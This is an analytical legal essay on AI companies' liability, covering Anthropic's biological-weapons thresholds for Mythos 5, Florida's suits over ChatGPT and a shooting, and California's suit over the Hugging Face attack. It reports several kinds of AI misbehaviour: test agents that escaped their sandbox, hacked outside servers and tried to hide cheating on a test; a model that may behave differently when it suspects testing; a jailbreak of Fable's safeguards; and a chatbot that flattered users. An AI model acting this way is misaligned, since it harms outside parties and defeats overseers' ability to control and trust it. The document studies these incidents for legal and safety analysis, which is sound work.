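Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The lower one concerns helping people with basic technical training make known weapons. Anthropic treats Mythos 5 as having reached it and applies safeguards accordingly. The higher one concerns new weapons, and its wording changed between April and June.

In April, a model crossed the higher threshold if it could "significantly help" teams with expert backing and moderate resources make weapons far more damaging than COVID-19. By June, under version 3.3 of the policy, the model had to be able to replace scarce human experts well enough that a well-resourced team could do everything from design to use without recruiting one of a few world-leading specialists.

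Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 fell below the threshold as newly worded, but said this judgment was much less clear than for earlier models. It also thought the model could probably speed up expert teams working on new biological weapons and "materially increase their chances of success". That sounds like significant help under the April wording. Anthropic had warned in April that a literal reading of the old text would cover many existing models, and that it would probably revise it. The new wording may well be better, but a prosecutor would show jurors both versions because the change moved the threshold in the direction that kept the next model below it.

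The evidence was mixed. In one exercise, six biologists, each working with an expert in using AI, had 16 hours to design a defence against an imaginary crop disease. Three were specialists in plant disease and three were not. Two of the three non-specialist teams beat every specialist team. This suggests that the model made up for much of the non-specialists' missing knowledge, which is what the threshold concerns. It does not show that the non-specialist teams were better, because they would have taken the top two places one time in five if all six teams had been equally good.

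In another trial, five teams planned a biological catastrophe with the model's help, and every plan had critical gaps. Testers found that Mythos 5 rarely produced new ideas and often noticed a flaw in a plan but proceeded anyway. Anthropic could not check whether any of the designs would work in a laboratory.

It rated the risk from new weapons as low, though higher than for any previous model and with significant uncertainty. It said a determined and well-resourced state could have "a significant chance" of gaining access to the model's biological abilities without safeguards, for example by stealing the weights. It didn't think such states were prioritising this. The classifiers can't stop someone who has the weights, so that danger comes from creating and storing the model as much as from releasing it.

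### The export-control order

Three days after the release, the US government put export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which barred foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Public access to Fable returned on 1 July. American law requires no licence to release a frontier model, but export controls gave the government a way to stop one.

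According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon researchers bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code that exploited the flaw. Anthropic says it then tested other models and found that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit.

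This is a fairly good marginal-risk argument because Anthropic compared specific models on the task in question. The comparison shows that this output added little danger, but it doesn't rule out that the same method could have unlocked something worse. Anthropic says, however, that the method gave access only to routine defensive work that the company had blocked as a precaution.

Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier that blocks the method more than 99% of the time, though it also interrupts harmless coding more often. It also promised to give the government earlier access to its strongest models and their safeguards. It began work with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. In the draft scale, severity depends on how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it enables, how easy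 it is to use and how easy it is to find.

The episode would matter in a later lawsuit over Fable, because after June Anthropic could no longer claim to be unaware that outsiders could get past the safeguards. In its defense, the company could point out that it took the model down, though the order left it little choice, and that it investigated and fixed the problem before restoring access. That response would be hard to describe as disregarding a risk.

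### The September and November versions

Anthropic replaced the June models with versions 5.1 in September and 5.2 in November. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for version 5.1 rated the risk from misaligned behaviour "low", up from "very low", after disclosures of incidents. The company still released the model, and no rule in the policy makes a release depend on which of those two ratings a model receives.

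Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the product page for the November version, warns that the model's abilities could help people mount wide-reaching cyberattacks or build dangerous biological weapons. On one hacking test, Mythos 5.2 scored 76.3%, up from 61.7% for Mythos 5.1. Claude Opus 5.5, a cheaper model on general sale, scored 67.6% with its safeguards off, overtaking the restricted Mythos 5.1 within a few months. A growing number of products therefore depend on classifiers to keep such abilities away from attackers.

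The approach to access stayed much the same. Fable 5.2 passes flagged questions about hacking to Opus 4.8 and flagged questions about biology to Opus 5. Security teams and life scientists can apply for fewer restrictions, and since October the security programme has had three levels of access. Anthropic had also narrowed the biology safeguards to block fewer harmless questions. That hinders researchers less, though it makes the release depend more on the classifier's accuracy.

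Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher biology threshold. Zvi Mowshowitz, the blogger who had criticised the hidden safeguard, agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

### Evidence on how likely harm was

The best experiment on biological misuse tested much older models. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026), 153 novices worked in a real laboratory, some with help from mid-2025 AI models and some without. About 5% of those with AI help completed the core set of tasks, compared with nearly 7% of those without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

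This is good evidence that those models did not turn most beginners into capable virologists, but weaker evidence that they made no difference, because so few people in either group finished. When the researchers pooled the results for individual tasks, their best estimate was that AI help multiplied the success rate by 1.4, with a plausible range from about 0.7 to 2.6. Under the epidemic limit worked out earlier, a company could allow a model to raise a novice's chance of success at each stage from 10% to 22%, a factor of 2.2. Because the plausible range extends above 2.2, even this trial could not show that the models were within that limit.

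The trial is even weaker evidence about Mythos 5.2, which came more than a year later. Anthropic's own tests used current models but mostly judged written plans, while the trial tested whether people could do the work by hand. A company defending a release would want a trial like this one on the model it was releasing, but that would take months, and by then the company would probably have a stronger model.

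Harm from the model's own behaviour is a separate danger. METR's *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in October, examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July, the risk of catastrophe from its models' misalignment was low. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

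The review helps Anthropic defend its releases up to July, since an informed outsider reached the same conclusion about the risk. It helps much less with later ones, because that defense relies on limitations in the models that Anthropic is working to remove.

Another problem with behavioural tests is that a model may act differently if it suspects it is being tested. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute found that an early version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment test in 96% of cases. Suppose a company runs 1,000 such tests and sees no bad behaviour. If the model behaves the same way in tests and in real work, its true rate of bad behaviour is probably below 0.3%. If it behaves well whenever it suspects a test, only the 40 tests it did not suspect are informative, and the rate could be as high as 7%.

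Nobody has shown that Mythos 5.2 behaves well only when it suspects it is being tested. Anthropic had looked for such an effect in Mythos 5 by suppressing the model's internal signs of suspicion and by watching staff use it for real work. It thought suspicion was unlikely to have undermined its overall conclusions. Still, a company aware of the 96% figure knows that its best evidence of good behaviour may be much weaker than it looks.

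### Staff estimates of extinction risk as evidence of awareness

In September 2026, Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and warned that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, personally estimated the risk of extinction within a decade at above 10%, though he considered current models low-risk. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (2026) reports both the resignation and the estimate.

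Hubinger's 10% figure was an estimate of the danger from AI as a whole over ten years, including models that nobody has built yet. The release of Fable 5.2 is one small part of that, and recklessness concerns only the risk from the conduct charged. A prosecutor might still want to cite the figure to a jury, because almost any activity with a one-in-ten chance of killing everyone would count as a substantial risk.

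Converting the 10% into a risk per release requires further assumptions. If the industry makes 200 frontier releases in the decade and each carries an equal share of the risk, each has a 1 in 2,000 chance of causing extinction, or four million expected deaths in a world of eight billion people. If instead 99% of the risk comes from models that do not exist yet, and 20 current releases share the rest equally, the chance for each current release is 1 in 20,000. If rivals would cause the same disaster anyway, the risk that one release adds might be close to zero. Hubinger's view that current models are low-risk supports the lower figures, and a prosecutor who relied on his estimate would have trouble keeping that view from the jury.

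The prosecutor might reply that each release adds to the larger danger by funding the next model and pushing rivals to hurry. Anthropic partly accepts this, since it blocks Fable from helping other developers build frontier models. But extinction by that route would require many later decisions, by Anthropic and by others, and a court could well find the link too remote. The prosecutor could instead charge the whole enterprise of building ever stronger models, but that would conflict with the Colorado court's insistence in Hall's case on a specific description of the dangerous conduct. No court has considered such a charge against an AI company.

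Coxon's resignation makes it hard for Anthropic's leaders to say that nobody had warned them, though it doesn't prove that he was right. He warned about the direction of an industry, not about a specific danger like the two dogs in *People v. Knoller*. To show that the leaders were aware of the risk from a particular release, a prosecutor would need something closer to a memo saying that this model's safeguards would fail.

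Hubinger's number would also matter little on Johnson's account of risk, because jurors would judge the probability from the facts behind it. Anthropic's published findings are therefore more useful to a prosecutor than its employees' opinions. The company has said that Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers, that a state might steal it and that its safeguards can fail. Those statements concern a particular model and would be strong evidence that the company was aware of a risk. The dispute would then be about whether the remaining risk was substantial and whether the benefits justified it.

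The broader warnings could count for more against a future release. In April Anthropic wrote that its current methods "could easily be inadequate" to prevent catastrophic behaviour in significantly more advanced systems. It also called it "alarming" that the world seemed on course to build superhuman systems without stronger safety mechanisms across the industry. If Anthropic releases such a system while relying on much the same methods, a prosecutor will be able to use the company's own documents to show that it foresaw the danger, and Anthropic will no longer be able to cite the limited abilities that reassured METR as a defence.

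## Florida against OpenAI: a released chatbot judged after a shooting

On 17 April 2025 a gunman killed two people and injured six at Florida State University (FSU). Prosecutors later read the accused student Phoenix Ikner's conversations with OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI in April 2026, and on 1 June he filed a civil suit against the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Florida's cases concern harms that occurred after OpenAI released its models to hundreds of millions of people, usually harms to a few people at a time, whereas safety frameworks mostly concern a single catastrophe that has not happened.

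### The ten counts

The Florida Attorney General's Office's *Complaint* (2026) ranges from mass shootings to lawyers who cited court cases ChatGPT invented. Four of its ten counts rest on the Florida Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act, the state's consumer-protection law.

| Count | What Florida must prove | Awareness of the danger |
|---|---|---|
| Unfair, unconscionable and deceptive practices (four counts) | Practices that injure or mislead consumers, including taking data from children under 13 without their parents' consent | Not needed, though fines require that the company knew or should have known |
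| Negligence | Lack of reasonable care in designing, testing or warning about ChatGPT | Not needed |
| Gross negligence | Conduct that created an exceptional danger | Conscious disregard of people's lives or safety, or indifference to them |
| Design defect (strict liability) | A product less safe than consumers expect, or more dangerous than its benefits justify | Not needed |
| Failure to warn (strict liability) | No adequate warning of a danger | OpenAI knew or should have known of the danger |
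| Fraudulent misrepresentation (OpenAI only) | A false claim that ChatGPT is safe for teenagers, on which users relied | OpenAI knew the claim was false |
| Public nuisance | Continuing harm to public health or safety | Florida alleges that OpenAI knew or should have known |

Florida wants to hold Altman personally liable for "reckless and willful conduct", but under the consumer law a violation is willful if the defendant "knew or should have known" that the conduct was unfair or deceptive, which is closer to negligence than to recklessness. The fine is up to $10,000 per violation, so if a court counted each of a million Florida users as one violation, the maximum would be $10 billion. The gross negligence count is the closest to criminal recklessness, although "indifference" may cover someone who never thought about the danger.

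Florida courts judge unfairness by the same three conditions as the FTC, so they ask whether a practice's benefits outweigh the injury. The state argues that ChatGPT's dangers outweigh any benefit of having such a chatbot available. This weighs the whole product, or the whole tractor in Ohlhausen's image, and the argument is hard to win when millions of Floridians choose to use ChatGPT.

Florida's narrower argument is better. It objects to ChatGPT's tendency to agree with users, its imitation of human feeling, and its suggestions of new topics to prolong a conversation. OpenAI could have offered a chatbot without these features, so it should be able to justify their risk only by the benefits they add, which may be little more than a pleasant tone.

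Florida also includes the risk of human extinction in its design-defect count, citing OpenAI's own warnings. A design-defect claim is meant to compensate for harm that has occurred, so the warnings are unlikely to help Florida on that count except as evidence of what Altman knew.

### The launch of GPT-4o

The most specific allegations about a release decision concern GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched in May 2024. Florida alleges that OpenAI learned that Google planned to release a new model that spring and moved its own launch to the day before. The state also alleges that OpenAI tested GPT-4o for one week instead of the months it needed, and that Altman personally overruled safety staff who asked for more time. One employee later said, "They planned the launch after-party prior to knowing if it was safe". A member of the team that assesses catastrophic risks conceded that the schedule had squeezed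 the testing.

If witnesses confirm this, it would be strong evidence of carelessness. Launching a day before Google benefits OpenAI but does almost nothing for the public, so under Hand's formula the burden of waiting a few weeks was small. But most of the account comes from press reports and former employees, and Florida asserts everything except the defendants' public statements "upon information and belief".

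The link between the rushed tests and the later deaths is weaker. The team whose schedule was squeezed tested for catastrophic risks, such as help with weapons, and more time for those tests might not have revealed how the model would respond to a suicidal teenager over several months. Florida also quotes OpenAI's admission that GPT-4o had become "overly supportive but disingenuous". OpenAI was describing an update from April 2025, nearly a year after the launch, so testing in May 2024 could not have caught the problem. Florida's list of people who used GPT-4o "to devastating effect" does not include Ikner. The state may still prove that he used the model, but so far it has not tied the rushed launch to the shooting.

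### What Altman knew

Much of Florida's evidence about Altman's state of mind concerns AI as a whole. He said in 2015 that AI would probably lead to the end of the world, and he has described keeping guns, gas masks and a refuge in California in case AI attacks. Like Hubinger's estimate of extinction risk, these remarks have little bearing on whether a chatbot would help someone plan a shooting.

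OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 is more useful to the state because it warned that the model might give advice on committing crimes. Florida also alleges that Altman told the board in December 2022 that a safety panel had approved features of GPT-4, when the panel had not approved all of them. It says that in 2023 he claimed the company's lawyers had excused a model from safety review, a claim that surprised OpenAI's general counsel. These allegations bear on his honesty and how seriously he took the reviews, but they do not show that he foresaw the particular harms in the complaint.

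Altman's decision to overrule the safety staff could show more, depending on what they told him. If they warned him that GPT-4o encouraged self-harm, his position was like that of the dog owner in *People v. Knoller*. If they only asked for more time, he was aware that he didn't know how dangerous the model was. A prosecutor could call that wilful blindness only if he already suspected a serious danger.

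Altman also gave a justification at the TED conference in April 2025, when he said that people learn to build safe AI by releasing systems "while the stakes are relatively low". This argument is reasonable for dangers that no laboratory test would find, provided that the company acts on what it learns, but it gets weaker with each death the company hears about. Florida points out that Altman said this on the day Adam Raine, a 16-year-old ChatGPT user, killed himself. His parents sued in August, four months after the FSU shooting, so their suit could not have warned OpenAI before the shooting.

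### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI has so far responded to Florida's suit mostly on procedural grounds. It moved the case to federal court, arguing that the claims raised questions of federal law because they refer to a federal statute on children's privacy, as WQCS reported in *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon* (2026). Florida replied that it was suing only under state law. On 10 September, the federal court agreed that it had no jurisdiction and sent the case back, according to Mealey's in *Judge Sends Florida’s Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026). The federal court did not decide whether OpenAI did anything wrong, and the case is now in the circuit court for Highlands County.

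OpenAI has given a fuller defence in three private suits in a Florida federal court over the FSU shooting. It argues that it is not liable for a criminal's use of factual information and that ChatGPT is not a product (Law360, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). One victim's widow has told the court that the First Amendment's protection of free speech does not shield the company (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). The court does not appear to have ruled on OpenAI's request to dismiss.

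The point about factual information has some force. A librarian would tell anyone how a pistol works or when a student union is busy, and would not be sued for it. But librarians do not see one reader's questions in sequence. Florida alleges that Ikner discussed political violence, asked how many victims would bring notoriety, asked about the busiest times on campus and, minutes before the attack, asked how to operate his gun. Florida's claim is strongest if it concerns OpenAI's failure to build a system that connects such questions, rather than any single answer.

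It is less clear what reasonable care would have required. Suppose that one in 10 million users is planning a shooting, and that a detector catches 90% of them but wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the rest. Among 100 million users, it would find nine of the ten planners and flag about 100,000 innocent people. OpenAI could hardly report all of them to the police, but it could have the model stop discussing guns and crowds in the flagged conversations, which would inconvenience innocent users very little. Under the Carroll Towing formula, it is much easier to require this restriction than to require reports to the police.

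### What judges have decided in the private suits

The most informative ruling so far comes from *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, also in Florida. Sewell Setzer, who was 14, killed himself after months of intense conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI, a service that lets users talk to invented characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case go ahead.

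The judge held that a company that creates a foreseeable risk by releasing a chatbot can owe a duty of care to the people it endangers. She treated the app as a product for Garcia's claims about its design, such as the lack of age checks, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. She also declined, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech protected by the First Amendment.

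That distinction between design and ideas helps Florida with its complaints about flattery and missing parental controls. It helps much less with the shooting, where the state mainly objects to what ChatGPT told Ikner. A lawyer would try to describe the same facts as a design failure, arguing that the system had no working way to detect a planned attack.

*Garcia* did not establish whether the chatbot had caused the death. The judge had to assume that the mother's allegations were true, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before a jury could decide that question. The ruling applied Florida law, but it does not bind the court in Highlands County because it came from a single trial judge.

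Adam Raine's parents make a stronger factual claim in their California suit, *Raine v. OpenAI*. They allege that ChatGPT discouraged their son from letting his family find out he was suicidal, gave him practical help and offered to write his suicide note. OpenAI answered that he had misused the service in breach of its terms, that he had thought about suicide long before he used it, and that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. These are partly arguments about causation, because someone already at risk might have died anyway. They are not a complete answer, since a company can still hasten that person's death. The court does not appear to have ruled on that question yet.

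Section 230, a separate federal law, protects websites from liability for what their users post. It may not protect a chatbot's developer, because the model writes the answers itself, but higher courts have not yet ruled on this.

### Deaths that statistics can show but no single case can prove

Because these harms happen to individuals and recur, someone could eventually measure them. Suppose that among every million similar users, 10 would kill themselves in a year without a feature that makes the chatbot flatter them, and 15 would with it. The feature then causes five deaths per million users a year, or 500 a year among 100 million such users.

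Yet each of the 15 families would probably lose a lawsuit based on these figures alone. The chance that the feature caused any particular death is 5 in 15, or 33%, and a civil plaintiff normally has to show more than 50%. A family would need other evidence, such as the conversations. A prosecutor charging manslaughter over one of the deaths would find causation even harder to prove, because the criminal standard is proof beyond a reasonable doubt.

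Florida's public nuisance and consumer claims suit this kind of harm better than a private suit does, because a state that asks a court to remove the feature needs to show only the total harm. Nobody has published that total for ChatGPT, and the complaint relies on individual stories, which cannot show how many users would have come to harm without the chatbot or how many it has helped. But OpenAI has data from which researchers could estimate the effect, while no company has comparable data for an epidemic that has never happened.

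### The criminal investigation

Uthmeier said when he announced the investigation that "if ChatGPT were a person, it would be facing charges for murder" (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT*, 2026). The law does not treat ChatGPT as a person, so he would have to charge OpenAI or people who work there. The investigation was still open when Florida sued in June (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). Uthmeier does not appear to have brought charges since.

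Florida's criminal code offers him four main possibilities.

| Offence | State of mind | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Murder or attempted murder as a "principal", by aiding or counselling the killer | Intent that the crime take place | Nobody at OpenAI appears to have wanted a shooting |
| Second-degree murder | A "depraved mind", which Florida juries learn to look for in ill will, hatred, spite or evil intent | No sign of any of these |
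| Manslaughter by culpable negligence | Utter disregard for the safety of others | Whether death was likely, and causation |
| Culpable negligence without a death (a misdemeanour) | The same | Which conduct exposed whom to injury |

Manslaughter is the most plausible charge. Florida's standard jury instruction defines culpable negligence as consciously following a course of conduct that the defendant "must have known, or reasonably should have known" was likely to cause death or great bodily injury. This standard is easier for the prosecution to meet than the Model Penal Code's in one respect, because it does not strictly require awareness of the risk. But it seems to require a higher probability of harm, because death or great bodily injury must be likely, while the Code requires only a substantial risk of death. The Colorado Supreme Court refused to read similar words as requiring a probability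 above 50%, but a Florida court need not follow it.

The likelihood of a death depends on how the prosecutor describes OpenAI's conduct. If the conduct was answering Ikner, the chance that he would commit a mass shooting was tiny, unless his messages indicated a much higher risk. If the conduct was releasing ChatGPT to hundreds of millions of people, it was almost certain that at least one of them would use it in a killing. But nearly every mass product, including phones, maps and cars, is likely to contribute to a death, so the jury would then have to decide the case on whether OpenAI's precautions were grossly inadequate for something so widely useful.

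A prosecutor would also have to show who at OpenAI disregarded the risk. Nothing made public so far shows that any employee read Ikner's conversations before the attack. ChatGPT processed his messages and OpenAI's computers stored them, but under the usual rules, a company is treated as knowing only what its people know. If a reviewer had read the messages and left the account open, the case would be much stronger, because the company would have known about a particular dangerous man, not just that some users were bound to be dangerous. Otherwise, the prosecution would have to rely on what managers knew in general, including the 2023 warning about advice on crimes.

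### Causation through a user's crime

In a prosecution over the shooting, Florida would have to prove beyond a reasonable doubt that the victims would not have died as they did without OpenAI's conduct. The accused shooter already had a gun. The chatbot's advice on how to fire it, given minutes before the attack, might have made the difference for someone who had never used one, but many websites explain the same thing. Its advice on when the student union was busy could have affected how many people were there.

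The same complaint blames ChatGPT for the later killings of two graduate students at the University of South Florida, because it allegedly advised the accused man on disposing of bodies. Such advice can help a killer avoid arrest, but it causes a death only if it makes him more willing to kill.

Even if the shooting would not have happened without ChatGPT, the company would have contributed to the deaths only through the gunman's own choice. Florida's courts have faced this problem in cases about drag races. In *Velazquez v. State* (1990), two men had finished a race when one turned round, sped back and crashed to his death. An appeals court reversed the other driver's conviction because the dead man had, in effect, killed himself. But in *Jacobs v. State* (1966), a court upheld a racer's manslaughter conviction even though another racer had hit the oncoming car and killed its driver.

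A prosecution over a user's suicide would face an objection like the one in *Velazquez*, although a 16-year-old in distress is not much like an adult racing for fun. The FSU victims, like the oncoming driver in *Jacobs*, had no part in the danger. But the racers in *Jacobs* had agreed to break the law together, and OpenAI had no such agreement with Ikner.

In a closer case, Michigan juries in 2024 convicted both parents of a school shooter of involuntary manslaughter. They had bought him a gun, and on the morning of the attack the school showed them his violent drawings, but they did not take him home. Before the trials, an appeals court held that his decision to shoot did not necessarily break the chain of causation, because a jury could find that it was foreseeable. A user's crime therefore does not automatically protect OpenAI from liability. But foreseeability was much easier to prove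 against the parents, because they knew their son and had seen a warning that day.

Civil courts are more willing than criminal courts to hold someone responsible for failing to guard against another person's crime, so the private FSU suits could succeed even if a prosecution would not.

### Proposals to make AI companies criminally liable

On 8 September, Uthmeier proposed new criminal penalties for corporations whose chatbots engage in crimes, Espy (2026) reported in *Florida AG proposes criminal penalties for AI companies over chatbot crimes*. WFSU's *Florida's attorney general seeks new penalties for chatbot companies abetting crimes* (2026) describes them as penalties for companies whose AI products "aid or abet" crimes. A new offence could not apply to the FSU shooting, because the Constitution forbids punishing an act under a criminal law passed after it.

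One argument for the proposal is that existing penalties are trivial for a company. A corporation cannot go to prison, and the basic fine for manslaughter in Florida is $10,000, though a judge can raise it to double the offender's gain or the victim's loss. A conviction also condemns conduct in a way that damages do not, since a rich company can treat damages as a cost of doing business.

The main objection is that abetting a crime means helping on purpose, and the law doesn't recognise a chatbot as having a purpose. If the new offence required someone at the company to intend the crime, it would add little to the existing law on principals. If it required no fault, the company would commit a crime whenever a user deceived its model into helping with one, however good its safeguards. With hundreds of millions of users, that would happen regularly. Ramakrishnan's worry that liability makes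 models overcautious is stronger here, because a company can insure against damages but not against a conviction.

Epstein's complaint about fair notice in the Pinto case also applies here, because no legislature has said how often a model must refuse. A law that punished a company for its model's true statements would probably face a First Amendment challenge.

British law suggests a middle course. Under the Bribery Act 2010, a company commits an offence if someone acting for it pays a bribe, unless it can show that it had adequate procedures to prevent this. A similar law for AI would convict a company whose model gave serious help to a criminal, unless the company had tested the model, monitored its use and acted on warnings. This would encourage companies to look for dangers, which the law of recklessness can discourage them from doing. The law's effect would depend on who decides which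 procedures are adequate, and it would have little effect if courts simply accepted the industry's own frameworks.

Britain's Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007 requires a gross breach of a duty of care in which senior managers' decisions played a substantial part. If the chief executive pushed the launch through over his safety staff's objections, as Florida alleges, and the launch caused a death, it would fit that description well.

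### The motion to stop new models

On 28 September Uthmeier asked the Highlands County court for a temporary injunction before any trial. The injunction would stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails and bar minors in Florida from ChatGPT (Stan, 2026, *Stop calling it safe*). It would also restrict how the company collects children's data, how it advertises ChatGPT's safety and how far the chatbot imitates a person. The motion is part of the June lawsuit and separate from the criminal investigation (Rohrer, 2026, *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing*).

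Florida's most unusual argument is that OpenAI has already agreed that it should be restrained. The state's lawyers write that the defendants, through their public calls for restraint, "have asked the government to tie them to the mast". Uthmeier invited Altman to join the state's request if he had meant what he said about slowing down.

OpenAI's spokesman replied that the company wanted policies for the whole industry, "not just one company" (Walker and Lotz, 2026, in *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*). This position is consistent with OpenAI's calls for restraint, since a company can want every developer to slow down without agreeing to stop alone. Altman's statements are therefore good evidence that he sees a danger, but they do not amount to consent to this order.

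A Florida court normally has to make four findings before it grants a temporary injunction.

| Finding | Florida's argument | OpenAI's likely reply |
|---|---|---|
| The plaintiff will probably win its case | ChatGPT has misled consumers and contributed to deaths | The claims concern ChatGPT, not models that do not exist yet |
| Irreparable harm is likely without an order | Money cannot bring back the dead | The company has already paused its most capable training |
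| No other legal remedy is adequate | A trial may come too late | Damages and fines remain available |
| The order serves the public interest | It protects families, and the company itself wants restraint | It would deny the public better and perhaps safer models |

Florida courts have sometimes presumed irreparable harm when a government enforces a statute that provides for injunctions, as the state's consumer law does. That presumption would help Florida most with its requests about advertising and children, which closely match the complaint. Granting them would not require the judge to predict anything, because the conduct is going on now.

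The request about new models is much weaker. American courts prefer to stop conduct similar to what has already caused harm, and the deaths here involved chatbots that OpenAI had released, not models in training. Florida therefore cites incidents in which OpenAI's agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, broke through restrictions. Walker and Lotz list a hack of the AI company Hugging Face, attempts on US government websites and unauthorised access to an Australian health department site. The motion also cites reporting that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents, though most of those examined so far had caused no known harm outside the companies.

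These incidents are better evidence about dangerous development than the shooting is. But they are not in the June complaint, and none of its ten counts is about agents that attack other people's computers. Florida could amend the complaint, or argue that its nuisance claim covers any danger to the public from OpenAI's products. The judge would still have to explain how a consumer-protection case in one county justifies control over research in California.

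OpenAI can argue that no emergency exists because it has announced a pause in training its most capable models. Florida can answer that an order would burden OpenAI little while the pause lasts, and that without an order the company could end the pause whenever it liked.

An injunction would also be hard to word, because Florida requires it to describe in reasonable detail what it forbids. "Independent safety guardrails" does not specify who must be independent of OpenAI, what they would test or how much risk they could accept. To write a clear order, the judge would have to settle questions that California's and New York's legislatures left to the companies.

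Other plaintiffs have asked for narrower orders. In *Doe v. OpenAI*, a woman alleged that ChatGPT had reinforced the delusions of a former boyfriend who was stalking her. She asked a court to make OpenAI cut off his access, keep him from opening new accounts and tell her if he tried, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Should Court Order OpenAI to Cut off ChatGPT Access* (2026). Such an order addresses one known danger without affecting other users' access, so a judge could assess its harms and benefits far more easily than those of halting a company's research.

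The latest known decision in the case is the September one on jurisdiction. As of early December, there was no known ruling on Florida's motion. California has brought its own suit over the Hugging Face attack, which happened while OpenAI was testing its models rather than after a release.

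## California against OpenAI: the Hugging Face attack during testing

California's suit concerns models that OpenAI was testing and had not released. In July 2026, AI agents running on those models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The model mainly responsible was a research prototype that OpenAI never planned to release, so OpenAI would never have evaluated it for release.

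Thresholds tied to release can miss this kind of harm. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards during development only at the Critical level. The ban in California's vetoed SB 1047 exempted testing, and SB 53 requires reports on internal risks but doesn't forbid any. European rules may not cover a model used only internally either, according to *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, therefore relied on older, more general laws.

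### The attack

OpenAI was measuring how well several models could find and exploit flaws in software. It had set up agents running on these models to work separately and without internet access. Instead, hundreds of them communicated with each other, got online and attacked other organisations, as OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has since released, played a smaller part.

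The agents were trying to cheat on the test. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) recounts an investigation by METR and another research group, Redwood Research, which found that the agents already had a way to produce the answers without solving the problems. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, so that they could hide the cheating. OpenAI's scoring did not include the check they were trying to beat, so the attack did not help them.

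The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also broke into OpenAI's internal systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys. OpenAI says the events did not affect its customers' data.

California and OpenAI give different accounts of how OpenAI learned of the attack. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI says that its own monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, that its staff linked the agents to Hugging Face the next day, and that it then told Hugging Face. California says OpenAI learned of the attack from Hugging Face. A court may have to settle this, because late detection is better evidence of care than no detection. On either account, the worst of the attack was over about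 a week before OpenAI knew it was responsible.

### The complaint of 16 November

California Attorney General Bonta announced a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena at the end of September, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He filed suit in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November. Unlike Florida, California named only two OpenAI entities as defendants and not Sam Altman, though it left room to add others.

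The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* mainly argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable". The state alleges that OpenAI knew its models could take destructive and deceptive actions, put safeguards on the versions it released, and deliberately left those safeguards out during testing. OpenAI had assured the public that it tested models under strict control, but California alleges that the company broke its internal policies and, in the weeks before the attack, ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped.

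The state also says OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Stanciuc (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*, lists earlier cases at the Wikimedia Foundation, the software repository RubyGems and DseWiki, a German site. In Australia, agents took data from sites run by the government, and some reached employee records at other organisations. California complains that OpenAI answered its subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages, so there may be more cases.

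Bonta wants an injunction, an order to end the danger and the surrender of any profits from the practices. He also wants OpenAI to repay people and organisations that lost money, according to *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026). He is seeking civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant.

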